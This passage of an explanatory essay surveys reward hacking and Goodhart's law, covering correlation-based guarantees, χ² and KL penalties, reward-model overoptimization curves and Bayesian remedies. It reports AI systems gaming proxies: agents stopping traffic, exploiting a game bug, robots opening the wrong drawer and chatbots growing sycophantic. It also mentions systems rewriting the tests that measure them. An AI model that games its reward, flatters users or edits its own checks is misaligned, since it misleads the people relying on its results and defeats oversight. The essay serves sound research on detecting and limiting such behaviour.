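Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove the same inequality in a different way in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The first term is the gain if the goal keeps following the straight line, and the second is the most that the rest of the goal can subtract from that gain. No stronger guarantee is possible from r, Δ and χ² alone, because W might be a negative multiple of U.

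Suppose an investor selects the top share f of fund managers by past return. Each selected manager becomes 1/f times as common and the others disappear, so χ² = 1/f − 1. For normally distributed returns and a correlation of 0.8 with skill, the guarantee in standard deviations of skill is:

| Selected by return | Δ | χ² | Gain in skill if jointly normal | Guaranteed gain in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
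| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | +0.28 |
| Top third | 1.09 | 2 | 0.87 | +0.33 |
| Top fifth | 1.40 | 4 | 1.12 | +0.26 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 9 | 1.40 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | 2.13 | −3.62 |

The guarantee is positive exactly when Δ > χ√(1 − r²). For r = 0.8, it stops being positive when selection is stricter than about the top 11%. Even for r = 0.99, it stops being positive beyond about the top one in 500.

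These limits are pessimistic. In the worst case for the top tenth, skill rises steadily with return and then drops by 2.5 standard deviations exactly at the investor's cutoff. This is as contrived as H₂, because managers' skill does not depend on where an investor sets the cutoff. In the earlier example where bad managers gambled, the correlation was also 0.80, but selection did harm only when it was much stricter than the top tenth.

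The worst case can still occur without any such coincidence. In Gans's example, average quality equals the guaranteed minimum at every β. With only three answers, only one pattern of quality is uncorrelated with the score. Its size and sign can vary, and in this example the sign is the harmful one.

### When the guarantee does not apply

If the new policy produces a case that the base policy never produces, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. The goal's value in that case had no influence on r, so it could be anything. Kösen was such a case for the scout. The guarantee is also very weak if the base policy produces the case only very rarely. If a chatbot always gives an answer that used to have a probability of one in a trillion, χ² is about a trillion, and a correlation of 0.8 allows average quality to fall by about 600,000 standard deviations.

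The guarantee also depends on the true correlation under the base policy, but people usually have only an estimate from a sample. Suppose one case in a million has a proxy value of 5 and a goal value of −1,000, and the correlation among all other cases is 0.8. The rare case lowers the true correlation to 0.56. But a sample of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing no such case, and its correlation would then be about 0.8.

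Hidden causes can also make the formula's guarantee wrong. In the school where keenness led pupils both to take practice tests and to learn well, half the pupils took tests and the correlation was 0.64. Suppose the school makes everyone take them. If it calculates χ² from test-taking alone, Δ and χ² are both 1, and the formula appears to guarantee that 82% of pupils will learn well, but only 50% will. This calculation misses the rise, from 5% to 50%, in the share of pupils who take tests without being keen. Including keenness raises χ² to about 4.6 and lowers the guaranteed share to about 10%. The school therefore needs to know about every factor that affects learning and that its policy could redistribute.

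### Reward hacking and how to limit it

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* by two conditions: the proxy correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy, and a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The first condition excludes proxies that were bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a natural threshold, because past it the designer would have done better to keep the base policy. The threshold is lenient, though. In Gans's example, quality starts to fall when β passes 28.6, but the chatbot doesn't count as reward hacking until β passes 121.

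Their main theorem, in the same standard units, is

gain in the goal ≥ (Δ − √(1 − r²) · χ) / r

This is positive in exactly the same cases as the guarantee above, but never higher. For the top hundredth of fund managers, it gives −4.13 instead of −3.62. For a system that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate χ² from the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less.

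One way to use the theorem is to maximize the proxy minus a penalty of σ_M√(1 − r²) · χ. The base policy has a guaranteed gain of 0, so the policy with the highest guarantee has at least as much true reward as the base policy, though it may not have more. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy has a positive guarantee. They also construct problems, for any such correlation, in which the policy with the highest guarantee is the best policy.

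They tested the penalty in several simulations where the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy:

- In a traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true reward was short commutes. A system that optimized speed alone stopped its car on a motorway slip road. The traffic on the motorway then flowed freely while the cars behind it waited indefinitely.
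- In a pandemic simulation, the system set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulation of diabetes patients, the system gave insulin. The true reward measured the risk to the patient's health, and the proxy gave priority to the cost of the insulin.
- For a chatbot, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a much larger one.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the most successful strength and version of the χ² penalty.

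| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

Optimization led to reward hacking every time without a penalty, but adding the penalty made it improve on the base policy every time. In the traffic and insulin settings, optimization with the penalty achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but only 16% in the pandemic setting. There is no such figure for the chatbot because its "true" reward is a larger reward model, another proxy that Laidlaw and colleagues found could be exploited with enough optimization.

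The results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward. Someone who could see the true reward would have less need of a proxy. In the traffic experiment, the largest penalty that the theorem could require for any correlation gave a true reward of −1.85 thousand, still better than the base policy. A penalty one fifth as strong gave the best result, but a penalty one twentieth as strong gave −54 thousand. Someone who cannot see the true reward should therefore err toward a penalty that is too strong rather than too weak.

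### Why the choice of penalty matters

RLHF usually penalizes changes in a system's choices rather than changes in the situations it reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but they can differ greatly when a system acts repeatedly. If a system's chance of making an irreversible mistake rises from 0.01% to 0.1% per step, its choices at each step barely change, but its chance of making the mistake within 1,000 steps rises from about 10% to 63%. In the insulin setting, a policy that was only slightly more likely to give a little less insulin led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in choices did not improve on the base policy there, even at the best penalty strength.

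The KL divergence is also much less sensitive to rare cases than χ² is. If a policy makes an answer a million times as common, each use of that answer adds about a million to χ² but only about 14 to the KL divergence. In the chatbot experiment, a language model compared the trained chatbot's answers with the base policy's. With the χ² penalty, the trained chatbot won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons in all five runs. With the KL penalty, its median win rate was 51.5%, but in one run it won only 12%.

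Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence while gaining almost nothing in true quality. A simple construction shows how. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1, independently of its quality. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the chatbot answers as before. In the remaining case, it picks an answer whose error exceeds a million. The average score rises by about 1,500. The KL divergence is at most

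0.001 × log(10¹⁸) ≈ 0.04

and average quality has not changed. An even higher error target, chosen even more rarely, would raise the score further at a smaller KL divergence.

This trick doesn't work when errors are normally distributed. The chance of an error above t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so the KL divergence required grows with t² while the gain in score grows only with t. The trick also fails against a χ² penalty. In the construction above, χ² is about a trillion, and it is always at least Δ², so no policy can raise the score by many standard deviations without a large χ². The reward-model scores that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, so this trick may not be the usual reason that KL penalties fail in practice.

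### Reward models with low average error

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out answers. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. Low error therefore supports a limited amount of optimization, as high correlation does.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies what a reward model's low error on its training data guarantees about the policy that maximizes the modeled reward. A policy's *regret* is how far its true reward falls short of the best policy's, as a fraction of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. The paper calls a distribution of training data *safe* if optimizing any reward model with an average error of at most ε on those data gives a policy with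 regret below a given limit.

If every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough average error ε makes the data safe. But ε must be small compared with the share of the rarest answer. Suppose a bad answer makes up one billionth of the data, and choosing it would mean a regret of 10%. If the reward model overrates this answer by 10% of the range of rewards, the answer will look like the best one, but the average error will rise by only one ten-billionth of the range. To rule out this mistake, developers would need an average error below that, which is too small to measure realistically.

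For any fixed ε, many realistic data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy gives only answers that together make up less than a share ε of the data, because a reward model can then overrate those answers, score everything else correctly, and still pass the test. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The chatbot could give a harmful answer in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain hardly any answers in that style, so a reward model could rate them highly with almost no effect on its average error.

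Collecting different data may not help. If ε is 1% and there are 100 bad policies with no answers in common, the answers of at least one of them will make up at most 1% of any data the developers choose. Fluri and colleagues prove that every data distribution is unsafe in this case.

Penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference policy helps but does not remove the risk. If the data cover every answer and the reward model's error is small enough, the policy optimized with the penalty will do better than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. But for any fixed penalty and any allowed average error ε, the data are still unsafe if the answers of a worst possible policy are rare enough in them. The penalty for switching to that policy is finite, so a reward model can overrate its answers by enough to outweigh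 the penalty and still have a low average error because those answers are rare.

This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem because they do not fix the penalty in advance. Their penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and it also grows as the correlation falls. If the reward model hugely overrates a rare answer, the standard deviation rises and the correlation falls, so the penalty rises. But developers would have to know both quantities accurately, and a rare enough answer will probably not appear in the sample they use to estimate them. Their theorem also guarantees less, since a policy that merely matches the base policy may still have high regret.

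Fluri's summary describes the analysis as a worst case. The analysis shows that a harmful reward model could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one, and deep learning often does better than its worst case. The summary calls the results weak evidence that basic alignment techniques are not yet ready for high-stakes use, which seems about right.

### Training for the worst case

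Liu and colleagues go beyond adding a penalty and train the system to maximize the guaranteed gain itself. In effect, they train it to do as well as possible under the worst true reward compatible with the measured correlation. They compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues in the four settings above and a simple game about watering tomatoes. Their policies did better under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the actual one. The first result is partly to be expected, because the method trains for the worst-case reward. They also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic settings. Across a wide range of correlations, their policies earned higher rewards on average, with less variation.

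The method needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one when the true reward is unknown. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. These are settings of the algorithm, not measured correlations, and a guarantee based on r = 0.9 provides little assurance if the true correlation is 0.5.

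The system must also estimate L, the change in how often each case occurs. Both methods train a neural network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, then calculate L from its output. Liu and colleagues found that this estimate can fail in situations the base policy never visits, where the true penalty is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues' original version trained the network too little, so the new policy still visited some of these situations. More training greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and insulin settings, the network detected no such visits for any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them.

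## Experiments that raise optimization strength

A developer who raises optimization strength gradually and measures the goal at each step learns more than she would from a single correlation. She gets a curve of how the goal responds to optimization, and she may see the curve flatten before it turns down. Researchers have tested how well such curves predict the results of stronger optimization.

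### Fitted curves for reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Each smaller model served as a proxy, and the gold model's score was the goal.

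They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimization. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured optimization strength as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized behaviour and the original. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

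With either method, the gold score typically rose at first and later fell. If the score is 0 before optimization, these formulas fit the results well:

best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α, which reflects the early gains, and β, which reflects how quickly losses set in. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

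Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, and the coefficients roughly followed the logarithm of the model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the highest gold score that a reward model of a given size would allow. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than chance and did not fit this trend, so the researchers excluded them.

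They also tested a forecast. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later ran an experiment up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence, but it extends the tested range of d less than it seems to, because a 60-fold increase in n raises d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

Over longer distances, a lot depends on the formula. Suppose a developer has measured the goal for d between 1 and 2, and tries both formulas with coefficients that make them agree at the two ends:

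| d | d(1 − 0.2d) | d(0.8 − 0.2885 log d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 6 | −1.20 | 1.70 |

Between 1 and 2, the two curves never differ by more than 0.03, but one peaks at 2.5 and the other at 5.9. The developer faces the same problem as with the line and the curve, but can now use other people's experiments to choose between the two. Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error. For reinforcement learning, they rejected a version with log(1 + d), which behaves more sensibly near zero, because it extrapolated much worse.

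A curve for one method gives little information about the other. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same harm, so the researchers warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

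The curves are also averages over many questions, and a single question may not follow them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer among 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top-scoring answer among 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, so it too is an imperfect stand-in for people. A curve that predicts the gold score perfectly could still miss a decline in how well the answers match what people want.

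A more capable language model did not make the problem worse in this study. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. But the researchers tested only those two sizes, and capability has had a larger effect in other experiments.

### Larger agents and new strategies

Earlier the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in the Atari game Riverraid and in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, which Laidlaw and colleagues later adapted. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies and increased the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some experiments they instead varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

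The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those the drop was abrupt and came with a change of strategy. When the traffic proxy was average speed, small networks let the car merge onto the motorway, and only larger ones stopped it on the slip road. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions much sooner. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy did not measure the political damage from restricting people who see few signs of illness.

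Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, and their evidence supports this. The changes they call "abrupt" may have been steep but gradual, because each point on their curves is a separate agent of a particular size, and a steep change between two neighbouring sizes would look like a jump. But a developer who tests only a few sizes would get no more warning of a steep change than of a jump.

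Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving longer and shooting less, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they did well on both rewards. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward.

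Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, once early in training and once at the highest proxy reward. It was positive in most cases, including some where optimization lowered the true reward. The exception was the traffic example with the stopped car, where the correlation was negative, so that example does not show that a good correlation can fail. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same kind of proxy, but under a base policy that drove sensibly. The pairs with the highest correlations showed no reward hacking, so the correlation still helped identify which proxies to worry about.

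A new strategy that developers could not predict from a trend may also be hard to detect once it appears. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%.

### Why the goal turns down

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often stronger optimization of a proxy starts to lower the true reward. They used many small, randomly generated problems, such as finding a path through a grid. Each proxy mixed the true reward with another random reward, in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak.

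They write in their introduction that this happens "with high probability", which seems too strong for one case in five. That figure includes drops of any size, even those that leave the final policy far better than the starting one. It also depends on how the researchers generated their rewards, so it does not estimate how often proxies fail in practice. The result does confirm that the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves can occur without language models, and that it does not always occur.

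Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern with geometry. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with many dimensions. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. An optimizer moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides it along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90°, the true reward must rise on the way to the face, but it can fall as the point slides along the face.

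The same thing can happen in two dimensions. Suppose a pupil has 10 free hours a week and spends x hours on practice tests and y hours on lessons. Her learning is x + 2y, and her exam mark, the proxy, is 2x + y. If she starts from zero hours, her mark rises fastest when she adds two hours of tests for every hour of lessons. Once she has used all 10 hours this way, her mark is 16.7 and her learning is 13.3. She can then raise her mark only by swapping lessons for tests. When she has swapped them all, her mark is 20 and her learning has fallen to 10.

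Tests and lessons help her exactly as much at the end as they did at the start, but she has run out of time, so more of one now means less of the other. Early measurements would have shown learning and marks rising in perfect step, and someone who did not know about the 10-hour limit could not have told from them that this would stop.

This explanation leads to a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. At each step she measures the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved, and she stops when it falls below sin θ times the gain away from any face. In the pupil's case, the gain falls to 32% of what it was when her time runs out. The angle between the pupil's mark and her learning is about 37°, and sin 37° is 0.6, so under the rule she should stop. If the angle were below about 18°, she could safely go on.

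The rule requires no information about the true reward except θ. In the experiments it prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. It loses reward because it protects against every possible true reward within θ of the proxy. For example, if the pupil's learning were really 3x + y, the rule with θ = 37° would stop her at 23.3 when she could have reached 30.

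The rule's guarantee holds only if θ is at least as large as the true angle. Otherwise, the policy may do as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the way developers built the proxy, which again requires information from outside the proxy's own record. Their proof that the rule picks the best stopping point in the worst case also assumes that the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking. Without that assumption, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop in a worse place. In large problems, estimating the occupancy measure can also take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

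Slower progress on the proxy is a plausible warning sign in general. In Gans's example with three answers, the chatbot's average score had almost levelled off by the time quality peaked. But at the abrupt changes Pan and colleagues observed, the proxy reward rose rapidly as the true reward fell. A developer who compared only successive network sizes would have mistaken that rise for a breakthrough.

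### Predicting which errors will grow

A developer can sometimes predict a particular error before optimizing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. The covariance formula for small steps applies to errors as well as to quality, so weak optimization makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when the base policy's agreeing answers score higher on average than its correcting ones.

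Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake higher than answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

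They then used best-of-n sampling with an ordinary language model. As they had predicted, when n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher on average and decreased on the others. The test was not very hard, because the averages and the selection both used a reward model's scores. But it shows that average scores for one language model's answers can predict the direction of change in another's.

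The prediction can reverse under stronger optimization, as the researchers point out, because the highest scores then matter more than the average. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers correct the user and score 1. Of the half that agree, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10. Agreement has an average score of only 0.1, so the rule predicts that it will become rarer. Here is how often the selected answer agrees with the user:

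| Answers to choose from (n) | Selected answer agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A developer who stopped measuring at 10 answers would think that optimization had nearly eliminated the problem. With 100 or more answers to choose from, the set is increasingly likely to include one of the rare high-scoring agreeable answers, which is always selected when present.

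A remedy based on weak optimization can fail under stronger optimization for the same reason. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing agreement, but they have not tested this penalty. With the reweighting e^(βM) from the previous section, the chatbot in this example needs no penalty at β = 0.1 but a penalty of 4.4 points at β = 1.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) put predictions of this kind to a harder test by fully training robots. In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The proxy was Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots at work. Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success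 by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

The usual checks would not have revealed this. Success was rising, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Robometer looked accurate overall because most failures hardly moved anything and scored low, whereas opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. A single curve for the true reward, like the ones Gao and colleagues fitted, would not have revealed the problem either, because the curve would have been rising.

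Luo and colleagues predict that an error will become more common during training if its average score beforehand exceeds that of the outcomes it competes with. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure competes with every other outcome. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy cube. It chose between the cubes by position, so stacking the decoy competed only with stacking the red one. The table shows all nine tests. "Recipe" is Robometer's published training method, and "repaired" means that the researchers rescored each attempt after digitally putting back any object the robot should not have moved.

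| Test | Average score of the error | Average score of its competitors | Forecast before training? | Share of attempts with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | No | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B (a rival model) | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Other drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | No | 17% → 20% |
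| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | Yes | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, decoy in first position | Below 0.73 | 0.73 | Yes | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoys of two colours | Below 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 0% |

The rule predicted the right direction all nine times, if we count the small rise with the repaired drawer reward as no change. We count it that way because training on task completion produced a similar rise. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. Random guessing would have a 1 in 128 chance of getting all seven right, but these predictions are not independent, because they cover two tasks and six of them use some version of Robometer.

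The effect also carried over to a real robot. In 120 trials for each reward, policies trained in simulation with Robometer as the reward opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 10% for policies trained on task completion and 8% for the untrained policy.

The rule was much worse at predicting how much an error would grow. Between the two drawer layouts, the one with the larger gap in Robometer's scores had the smaller increase in errors. Predictions of size were better when the drawer robot could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer its movements. Across 26 settings in the two tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in the error was 0.89. But these were not forecasts, because the optimization strength in each prediction was set to match the reward that training actually reached. Under the strongest optimization of this kind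 in the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer became the main kind of failure and success fell, as in the example with the agreeable chatbot.

Scores alone are not enough to use the rule. Someone also has to suspect the error, label it in a sample of attempts, and know which alternatives to compare it with. Any completed stack scores well above a failure to stack, so if Luo and colleagues had compared decoy stacks with all other attempts, they would probably have forecast growth in all three unrepaired stacking tests and been wrong in two. If the untrained robot never makes an error, that error has no average score to compare. Luo and colleagues call their rule a first-order description because, as they acknowledge, full training can create new behaviour.

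### How far to extend a curve

Results at several optimization strengths can reveal a bend in the curve that a single correlation does not show, and Gao and colleagues' forecast shows that people can sometimes extend such a curve successfully. If the same formula has held for similar models under the same optimization method, a developer has good reason to trust it a little beyond her last measurement, but much less reason to trust it at twice the distance, where formulas that fit the data equally well may give different predictions about whether optimization helps at all.

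Her confidence should also depend on whether the system will keep raising the proxy in the same way. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating their results because none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively, and their formulas may not hold for systems that are. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression from exaggerating features that people like, such as length, to exploiting the biases of an AI judge, and then to rewriting the tests that measure success. A curve fitted while a system is padding its answers gives little information about what will happen once it can edit the tests.

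Measuring again as optimization proceeds shortens the distance each curve has to cover. Gao and colleagues apply their formula to reinforcement learning divided into k equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single stage. With the coefficients in the earlier table and d = 6, four stages would raise the score from 1.7 to 4.1. The researchers did not test this, and they note that it can hold only up to some number of stages, because their formula probably fails over very short distances.

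## Bayesian uncertainty about the goal

A developer who cannot tell which of two curves is right does not have to bet on one of them. She can give each hypothesis a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule. She then chooses the proxy value with the highest expected goal:

E[G | M] = P(h₁ | data) · E[G | M, h₁] + P(h₂ | data) · E[G | M, h₂] + …

If the hypotheses are true as often as her probabilities imply, no other rule that uses the same information does better on average. Her results will also match her expectations on average, because her estimate already allows for every way the proxy can fail. Both results hold for the investor who knows that return and skill are jointly normal.

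### Armstrong's case for expected value

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argues that a system no longer has a Goodhart problem if it properly accounts for all our uncertainty about the goal. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag, losing 1 point per turn and 100 points for running over a baby. Given only these penalties, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases that people also valued. If its designers add that people value about one unfamiliar object in six, at a tenth of the baby's value (10 points), the robot takes a nine-turn route over two unfamiliar objects. Its expected loss is 9 + 2 × 10/6, or about 12.3 points.

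People tend to be overconfident about such numbers, but the robot can learn about this overconfidence too. Suppose they really value one object in three. They first say one in twelve, revise this to one in nine after some breakages, then to one in six, and stop there. A robot that has followed the revisions can see that their estimates are consistently too low and adopt one in three. It then risks crushing only one object.

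Armstrong's earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) shows how much the outcome depends on what the designers include. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spread over 1,005 variables, and investing x in a variable raises it from 0 to √x. The agent knows that people care about five of the variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. If it maximizes the mean of the known five, it raises each to about 14 and leaves the rest at zero. If it maximizes the expected mean of all 105 that people care about, it raises each of the five to about 8.2 and each of the other 1,000 to about 0.8. If it knows that people's welfare depends on the lowest of the 105, it raises every variable to about 1.

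The full model also has variables that take 40 times as many resources to raise. An agent that maximizes the mean almost ignores them. One that maximizes the expected minimum raises them once there are about 40 such variables, since people then almost certainly care about at least one. A commenter objected that the model omits regime change, in which optimization alters how the known variables behave. The reply was to expect such changes and include them in the utility. This would make the agent more cautious, but it works only if someone can assign a probability to the change.

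Distrusting a proxy gives information about the goal, as Armstrong points out in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). Suppose a factory counts straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails. If its owner thinks the count is equally likely to err in either direction, the possible errors cancel and he should maximize the count. But this requires him to consider the goal of making nails no more likely than its mirror image, twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. Once he rules out such goals, the errors no longer cancel.

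The school's curve also has a mirror image, in which each practice test helps more than the one before. If the school thought both curves equally likely, their average would be the straight line, and the school would set as many tests as possible. Teachers who find the downward-bending curve more believable are using information that isn't in last year's records.

Designers would have to supply a good deal of information about the goal. A commenter noted that someone who knows only that the proxy-maximizing policy is harmful still knows little about other policies with very high proxy values. A school that knows only that giving the maximum of 30 tests a week would do harm might choose 29.

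### The school's line and curve

Suppose the school gives the curved hypothesis a probability of p and the linear one the rest. Expected learning then peaks at

M = 9.5/p + 0.5

With p at 5%, expected learning is highest at 190.5 tests a week, which is more than one an hour, day and night. Learning at that point is 181 if the line is true and −1,624 if the curve is true. The school accepts this risk because expected learning is still about 91 (0.95 × 181 − 0.05 × 1,624).

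Last year's records barely affect the answer, so the number of tests the school sets depends mainly on the prior. With 100 pupils, the data change the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of 1.2 or less about two times in three, so a prior probability of 5% typically ends up between 4.2% and 5.9%.

A defender of the Bayesian reply can say that 190 tests is absurd because the school left out things it knows. One of them is that extra learning probably matters less to pupils who have already learned a lot. Suppose each further 10 units of learning are worth 37% as much as the previous 10, so that the value of learning G is 1 − e^(−G/10). Here are the best choices with and without this assumption:

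| Probability of the curve | Best M, every unit worth the same | Learning if the curve is true | Best M, diminishing returns | Learning if the curve is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950.5 | −44,222 | 28.5 | −12.2 |
| 5% | 190.5 | −1,624 | 23.3 | −3.9 |
| 50% | 19.5 | 0.49 | 13.9 | 4.2 |

Diminishing returns prevent most of the damage and make the prior matter much less, but the improvement depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of each additional unit takes 100 units rather than 10 to fall to 37% of its initial level, the best number of units at p = 5% is about 54, and the result is about −91 if the curve is true.

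Caution also sacrifices learning if the line is true, since 23.3 tests then produce 22 units of learning instead of 181. Wei Dai made a similar objection in the comments on Armstrong's post, warning that an AI that never resolves its uncertainty could waste astronomical resources on values people might have but don't. Armstrong thinks the loss can be acceptable when the alternative is probably to maximize the wrong thing, especially if human values have diminishing returns. He is right in the school's case, since 22 units provide 89% of the greatest possible value.

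### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, had once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). His first objection is that averaging several imperfect goals produces another imperfect goal. With p at 5%, the school's expected learning is

0.9525M − 0.0025M² + 0.008

The mixture is a third curve, which is wrong whichever hypothesis is true, and the school optimizes until it reaches that curve's peak. Demski expects a mixture to withstand more optimization than a single guess, but sees no reason it should withstand unlimited optimization.

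Demski accepts that a mixture can be the best guide to action without being true, provided its probabilities are objectively correct or exactly capture someone's own beliefs. But he thinks any distribution that people program into a machine will be, at best, good enough. Such a distribution is itself a proxy for the ideal one, and strong optimization may exploit the difference.

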